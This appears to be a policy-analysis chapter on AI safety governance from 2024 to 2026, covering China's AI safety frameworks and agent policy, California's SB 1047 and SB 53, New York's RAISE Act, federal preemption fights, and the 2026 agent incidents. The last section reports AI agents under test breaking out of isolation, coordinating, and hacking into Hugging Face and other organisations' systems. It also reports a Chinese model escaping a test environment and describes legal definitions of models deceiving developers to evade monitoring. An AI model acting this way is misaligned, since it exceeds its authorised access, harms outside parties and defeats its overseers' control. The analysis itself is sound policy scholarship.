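The 2024 passage is the best textual evidence of the faction's influence. Its ideas of resource acquisition, self-replication and power-seeking are recognisably from research on loss of control, and a censor or computer security specialist would not have needed them. In 2025 an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained the new principle as a protection against risks to human survival. But officials at the CAC could have taken the same ideas from the International AI Safety Report or the publications of American companies rather than from the four experts.

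The drafting process makes it hard to credit anyone in particular. A national committee on cybersecurity standards publishes the frameworks under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third version, names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, and describes the others only as professional bodies, research institutes and companies. The regulator's own experts were therefore prominent in the drafting. Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory may have been among the unnamed institutes.

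The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the standards committee TC260, says that AI models are starting to optimise themselves and that their progress is self-reinforcing. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology could exceed what people can foresee and control. A few lines later, it calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that the framework was not mandatory but that regulators might follow it when supervising AI products.

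The May 2026 policy on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, comes closer to a rule. In it, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry told developers to become better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the policy appeared, so the policy was not a response to that incident. The experts could plausibly have influenced the policy through the NDRC, whose official had vouched for CnAISDA, but nobody has shown that they did.

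According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, expects to be the first of its kind in the world. If it contains testable requirements for keeping agents under control, it would be the faction's first clear success with a binding rule in China. But mandatory standards can also address less than catastrophic dangers. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that on 2 December the industry ministry proposed one for humanoid robots that would stop them from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent.

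### The law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council said it would prepare a draft AI law that year. By August a group of scholars had written a proposal for one, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) examined. The government was still working on legislation three years later. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China "intends to accelerate" this work, and in August a senior diplomat told a UN meeting that research on broader legislation was moving faster.

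The most detailed plan came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that he promised safety standards and ethical guidance for every stage of a model's life, from development to use. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also offered companies transition periods and sandboxes where they could experiment under looser rules. A duty to disclose incidents would match what safety groups have sought in Europe and Australia. Wang gave no date for the law.

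China's experts gained access years ago, so Risse-Kappen's argument about centralised states would predict quicker results. Competition among the ministries, which Sheehan describes as "fractious", and the leadership's wish for growth both help to explain the delay. The regulation on generative AI illustrates the wish for growth. The April 2023 draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate". After companies and scholars objected, the final version in July was much less restrictive and gave development and safety equal weight. The CAC had to give way even on content, its main responsibility, so experts with a more speculative concern were unlikely to get strict rules quickly.

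### Other explanations for China's policy

The best explanation for CnAISDA's form is that Beijing wanted diplomatic status. It would have hired staff if it had wanted the network to test Chinese models, and it would have given the network a website in Chinese if it had wanted to address Chinese companies. Beijing has pursued the same aim on a larger scale with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. The national legislature ratified its founding agreement on 6 November 2026 (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that such efforts are meant to spread a view of AI governance that favours state control over individual rights, and that they have gained from the American withdrawal from international forums.

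Status is a weaker explanation for the network's choice of topics. A network founded only for appearances could have left out loss of control, as France and India had just done, without offending anyone. Its reference to existential risk probably came from the experts. Diplomacy also doesn't explain the domestic rules well. Sheehan concluded from the regulations and conversations with Chinese policy actors that global leadership in AI governance was only a "nice-to-have".

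China's most forceful AI rules came from the party's concern with controlling information. Officials wrote these binding rules within a few years and set up a system to apply them. Providers of recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and chatbots must file details with a government registry and assess their own security, and some companies have made more than five filings for a single app. Loss of control over AI appears mostly in advisory texts, with no comparable requirements.

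State security has become more important since American models got better at hacking. In a September 2026 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cyber work could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also wrote about hostile forces spreading political rumours, foreign spies collecting data, users exposing secrets to foreign AI products, and changes in warfare. He wanted a national platform to monitor AI risks and faster legislation on AI research, development and use. The faction has asked for a similar law, but for almost entirely different reasons.

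In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. They would cover models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. A spokesperson said one purpose was to ensure that AI "remains under human control", but the main effect would be to keep valuable technology in China. Officials can evidently now use the experts' vocabulary for policies with other aims, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that the experts had any part in them.

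Fear of American models explains the events of 2026 better than earlier ones. The first framework described a power-seeking AI in September 2024, well before Mythos existed, and treated it as a risk that could arise in anyone's technology. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Singer and colleagues had predicted that Chinese leaders would worry more about dangers from Chinese laboratories than about foreign products that most citizens cannot use.

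Without the four experts and their allies, China would very probably still have censored chatbots, labelled deepfakes and defended its networks against AI-assisted attacks. It might well have sent a representative to join the safety institutes. It would have been less likely to mention existential risk in a founding document, and perhaps slower to include loss of control in official frameworks. They have thus put their concerns on the agenda and obtained an institution, though an insubstantial one, and they may have helped to shape the agent guidelines. There is no visible enforcement against catastrophic risk yet.

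### Beijing's reply to American calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed it. In the essay, Amodei also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

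State media responded within two days. The nationalist newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a China Daily editorial described the three executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

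Part of this objection was fair. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, noted that Amodei wanted to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. A Chinese official has little reason to join a slowdown that would leave his country permanently behind. Amodei himself told an American broadcaster that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. But Xiang's complaint doesn't show that the danger is invented, because a company can describe a real risk and still recommend a remedy that serves its own interests.

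The newspapers mostly attacked Amodei's motives and did not dispute the danger itself. Global Times even argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering". The same day, in Jinan, the standards committee released the third framework with its passage on self-improving AI. The document is bilingual and runs to some 130 pages, so the committee could hardly have written it in response to an essay published two days earlier. By the next day Guo had called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Later that month China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

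The quarrel makes the experts' position more delicate. In 2023 their contacts with Western scientists were an asset, but when the same warnings come with demands for chip controls, a colleague can accuse anyone who repeats the warnings of helping the United States. Fu has been careful to keep some distance. In her article on CnAISDA's launch, she called for cooperation on catastrophic risk but defended openly published models, in which Chinese companies are strong, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She granted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that more people can find their faults. Tse told reporters during the quarrel that Chinese and American experts largely agreed about the risks and differed over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

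## US states, 2024 to 2026: safety laws and the attempts to override them

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had imposed the only federal duty on American AI developers aimed specifically at catastrophic risk. Congress did not replace that duty, and by December 2026 it had passed no general AI statute. The safety faction instead won binding rules from state legislatures, then had to defend them against efforts by Trump and the AI industry to override them with federal law.

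A state law can have national effects when AI companies are based in that state or sell there. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. Developers based elsewhere still want customers in California and New York, and few would write a separate safety plan for the rest of the country. Documents that companies publish for California can also be read by people in any other state.

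States have also been much busier than Congress. They considered more than 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In 2025, state legislators introduced 1,134 and enacted 131, by an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California passed more than a dozen that year. Only a few of these bills dealt with catastrophic risk.

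### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill, which means they bring the idea to a legislator, help draft it and organise support. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, which was a youth organisation that worked on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic inequality.

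The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included the same level of harm caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the act would be a serious crime for a person. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

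A California State Assembly committee analysis proposed independent audits from 2028, and the final bill moved them up to 2026. In August Wiener weakened other provisions, several at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements, and he replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

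Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that rules about national security belonged in federal law. Others worried about the bill's effect on openly published models, whose developers cannot control what users do with them. The final text partly addressed this concern by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But it still required them to take reasonable care over foreseeable modifications, so openly publishing a very large model would have carried some legal risk.

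Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, and more than 100 people from the film industry also asked Newsom to sign. Many of them had gone on strike the year before over the use of AI to copy performers, and they were better known to the public than any research non-profit.

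Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His first main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. His second was that it applied strict standards to large systems even for simple tasks, regardless of whether the use involved critical decisions or sensitive data. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified.

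The commentator thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the bill amounted to requiring companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. By that description, Newsom had exaggerated the burden. But the description omits the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which companies disliked most.

Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The legislature had also sent him proposals on deepfakes, misinformation and privacy. In California at least, attention to catastrophic risk did not stop legislators from acting on present harms, as critics in Washington had feared it would.

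The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors called the decision a setback and promised to keep working on legislation.

### The report that followed

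On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts to help the state develop workable rules. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June. They recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system, and third-party assessments. They also warned against relying on computation alone to decide which models to regulate.

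Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53. By the end of February 2025 it contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both taken from SB 1047. He added the transparency and incident reporting duties in July, after the final report was published. The legislative findings in the enacted law cite the report twice.

The order of events suggests that the experts made several of the safety faction's older ideas acceptable. SB 1047 had already included requirements to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. But Newsom had commissioned the experts' report, and a prominent opponent of SB 1047 had helped to write it, which made it harder for him to reject those ideas again as unscientific. This resembles the mechanism Haas described, except that Newsom chose the experts after he had rejected the policy.

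SB 53 had much the same backers as its predecessor. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists its sponsors as Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a safety group that replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Trade associations still opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European rules. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

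### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in scope | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
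| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; penalties tied to the cost of training | No general duty of care; up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Transparency | Published safety protocol, with redactions | Published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
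| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees of developers and of their contractors | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state agencies |

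SB 53 exposes companies to much less liability than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The penalty for a first such violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used for training. Because every covered model cost at least $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaking its own framework, but does not make it liable for the harm itself.

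The two bills also define incidents differently. SB 1047 covered any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model or the failure of important controls. The new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists four categories, three of which require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore not count as an incident under the new law, unless it had also deceived its developer.

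That fourth category is the clearest sign of the safety faction's influence on the wording, and it resembles the clause on deception in Biden's order. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. That is a fair summary, but SB 53 also contains some duties of its own. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public would otherwise learn nothing about. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The attorney general can also hold a company to its published framework, which makes enforceable the kind of promise that companies made voluntarily in Seoul. A company can still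 change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Was the weaker bill the price of passage?

The safety groups gave up every provision that would have let someone outside the company judge a model or stop its release. They kept the provisions on publication, reporting and protection for some employees. Comparing the two bills gives fairly good evidence that Newsom would not have signed without these concessions. The bills were only a year apart, and the governor, the author and two of the three sponsors were the same.

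Newsom's stated reasons only partly explain why he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and didn't distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, doesn't make that distinction either. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts companies with smaller revenues from most of its duties, so it covers even fewer developers. The duties in SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped, and the companies' reaction to them, therefore probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

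By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, the expert report had given him political cover, Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, and Trump had removed the federal rules that Newsom could point to in 2024. Several large developers had also just signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asked for similar documents. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both innovation and public safety. Newsom recommended it to other states as a blueprint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A governor with national ambitions could gain from signing it.

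With these changes, Newsom might have accepted somewhat more. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September, before Newsom had to decide on the bill. So nobody can tell whether he would have vetoed it over audits that were more than four years away. The sponsors clearly had to give up a lot, but possibly not as much as they did.

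The best alternative explanation for the law is that companies no longer objected to it. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a rule requiring companies to publish what they already write is easy to pass. But the companies could have kept their promises voluntary, and some tried to. Without the sponsoring groups, California would very probably still have passed laws on chatbots and deepfakes in these years, but a law on biological weapons and loss of control would have been much less likely, because the groups both proposed it and campaigned for it.

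SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The law makes such a complaint possible, but only the attorney general can sue. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, and until then outsiders can see little of how officials use the law.

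### New York and other states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill. Bores, like Wiener, ran for Congress in 2026. As passed, the bill prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

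Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill for six months. New York governors often sign a bill only after legislators promise to amend it, and she signed this one in December on those terms. The amendments replaced much of the text with language close to SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases, lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and applied the duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

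Bores and Gounardes kept two provisions that go further than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In both states, the legislature approved a rule that could have kept a model off the market, and a Democratic governor accepted only transparency and reporting requirements. Hochul also had California's law to copy, and companies could argue that two large states should have matching rules. Wiener's concessions to get Newsom's signature therefore helped set the terms for New York. For safety advocates, this is a disadvantage of starting with a modest law, though a second state can still add to it, as New York did with its shorter deadline.

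Legislators in Illinois and Utah also took up frontier safety, in Illinois through SB 315. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the proposal in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia, a conservative from a Republican state, wants much the same duties as Wiener, which suggests that the issue had not yet become purely partisan.

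Other California laws that took effect in 2026 address more immediate harms. Since January, developers of generative AI have had to publish information about their training data. A law on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond safely when someone mentions suicide. Operators must also regularly remind children to take a break. People harmed by violations of this law may sue, a right that SB 53 gives only to employees who suffer retaliation.

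### What persuades a state legislator?

In most campaigns for these laws, no one can tell which message changed a legislator's mind. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on an early stage of persuasion. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the country, randomly assigning each office one of six messages.

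Some offices received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition error or one about growing competition between the United States and China. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background about the think tank and a link to its website. Some messages stressed economic and technological competition, while others stressed the ethical and social effects of AI. All the messages invited the legislator to a webinar in December.

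Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The gap is too small to be good evidence that stories work better, and the researchers conclude only that stories are as effective as expert information. Ethical messages drew as much interest as economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this held regardless of party.

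These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, 134 would have responded to a story. Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with little experience of AI policy. An advocate can therefore expect the most attention in a state with a well-staffed legislature and no AI laws yet.

Random assignment gives the study an advantage over ControlAI's count of supporters in Parliament. But it measured clicks on a link, which are weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. Clicking takes almost no effort, and an assistant may have done it. No trade association was sending the same office a rebuttal, and no legislator had to choose between the think tank and a large employer in the district. The study also took place a year before ChatGPT, and the examples the researchers describe did not concern extinction or loss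 of control. It shows that an unfamiliar group can get a legislative office's attention, which is at most influence over the agenda.

### The moratorium and the Senate's 99 votes

Technology companies did not want to fight in 50 legislatures. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. If the clause had become law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been largely useless.

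Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, argued that differing state definitions and duties would burden small companies most. They also feared that one strict state could in practice set rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, later estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption by companies. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

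In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would satisfy the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights, but abandoned it a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium.

Safety groups had lobbied against the clause, but they could not have produced such a vote. Several larger groups supplied the numbers, each for reasons of its own:

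- State officials defended their powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators wrote to Congress.
- Child-safety organisations and parents feared that states would lose the power to act against harmful chatbots and social media. They could tell the kind of personal story that Schiff and Schiff had found effective.
- Musicians and actors wanted to keep laws against copying their voices and faces. Tennessee had passed one in 2024, which helps explain why Blackburn led the revolt.
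- Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrusted the large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said that she had not known about the clause and would not have supported it.

The vote overstates senators' opposition to preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause was certain to fail and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators who did so would have opposed safety rules such as SB 1047. The moratorium would probably still have failed without the safety groups. They helped to coordinate letters and keep attention on the issue, but the decisive opposition came from Republicans who cared about children, artists and states' rights.

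The result still helped the safety groups a great deal, because ten weeks later California's legislature could pass SB 53 without wondering whether the state would be allowed to enforce it. In terms of Sabatier's theory, the groups had found allies who shared their opponent but few of their core beliefs.

### Preemption by executive order

Industry allies tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill at the end of 2025 and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump promised that future legislation would leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

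A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of lawsuits evidently did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order.

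The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the framework, but EPIC thought it protected people too little. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as overridden where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state law.

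Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC objected that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. Here the campaign against state AI laws hurt people concerned with present harms more than the safety faction.

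Legislators elsewhere kept passing laws. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, despite a veto request from CCIA, which said the bill risked a fragmented set of rules.

### Congress looks for a trade

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years but require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such audits. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would give existing federal AI programmes a basis in statute, which Biden's safety institute never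 had.

Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the bipartisan draft bill, which would preempt state AI laws for three years, within hours. Their main complaint was that it would freeze state consumer protections, but GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a narrower preemption, of laws on AI development. This affected safety advocates more directly, because the laws they had won were laws on development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

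Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI and for users, protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy.

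These exceptions match the divisions within the 2025 coalition. Child-safety groups could keep nearly everything they wanted from the states, while the three areas reserved for Congress are those in which AI safety groups had worked hardest. Fiefia also opposes broad preemption, and told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. If Congress offered that division, some of the AI safety groups' strongest allies might have no further reason to oppose preemption.

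Even if it overrode state laws, a federal law with independent audits could do more about catastrophic risk than SB 53, and it would apply in every state. The danger for safety groups is that Congress might pass a weak law, forbid states to add to it and then not revisit it for years. A three-year limit on that ban reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because frontier models can improve a lot in that time.

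After the November elections gave Democrats both houses of the next Congress, Trahan moved away from the original bargain. On 19 November she published an outline that would turn the bill's preemption into a "floor", so that it would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

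A federal floor would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it would deny industry most of what it hoped to gain, since companies would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the same December panel that preemption was not an end in itself and that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach. He and Butler both favour federal legislation, but Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

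Safety groups also gained a more permanent foothold in the House in November, when more than two dozen members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents. Its members cannot easily settle the dispute over preemption. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan work but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because government is divided. Democrats can pass minimum federal standards in the House with their own votes, but they would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. The bill would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

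## The incidents of 2026: did visible failures give safety groups more influence?

In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents under test had entered other organisations' computers. After that, it was harder for legislators who doubted the safety faction to say that AI systems acting beyond human control were hypothetical. The disclosures are a good test of Kingdon's idea that a focusing event can open a policy window. Several places already had bills and institutions, so we can compare what governments were planning in June with what they had done by December.

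### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published AI models, announced that someone had attacked its systems. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

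On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. It reported a fourth case in September. That month OpenAI told the Australian government that in June one of its models had got into private files on a Medicare statistics portal.

Nobody was hurt, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack had done minimal economic damage. But he thought more capable but equally misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That forecast is one executive's judgement. The incidents show only that agents can go well beyond their task and that several companies had failed to contain them.

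Safety researchers had predicted that agents would disobey in this way, but ordinary carelessness could also explain the incidents. Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it made no difference to the politics which explanation was right. Either one gives a government some reason to act, though disobedient agents would require more than the security standards needed to address carelessness.

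### The employees' letter and the companies' requests

In late July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The published count of signatures was 1,171 and later passed 1,200. Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

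The request was modest. The signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask for one yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat to human survival, so people with different views could sign. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, quotes some of these views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

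The letter was partly the safety faction's work. The Decoder reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, and Encode had sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills. The organisers probably began before OpenAI's disclosure, since collecting more than a thousand names from rival companies takes time. The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and its stated concern is that companies may soon automate AI research, so the attack did more to draw attention to the letter than to shape its content.

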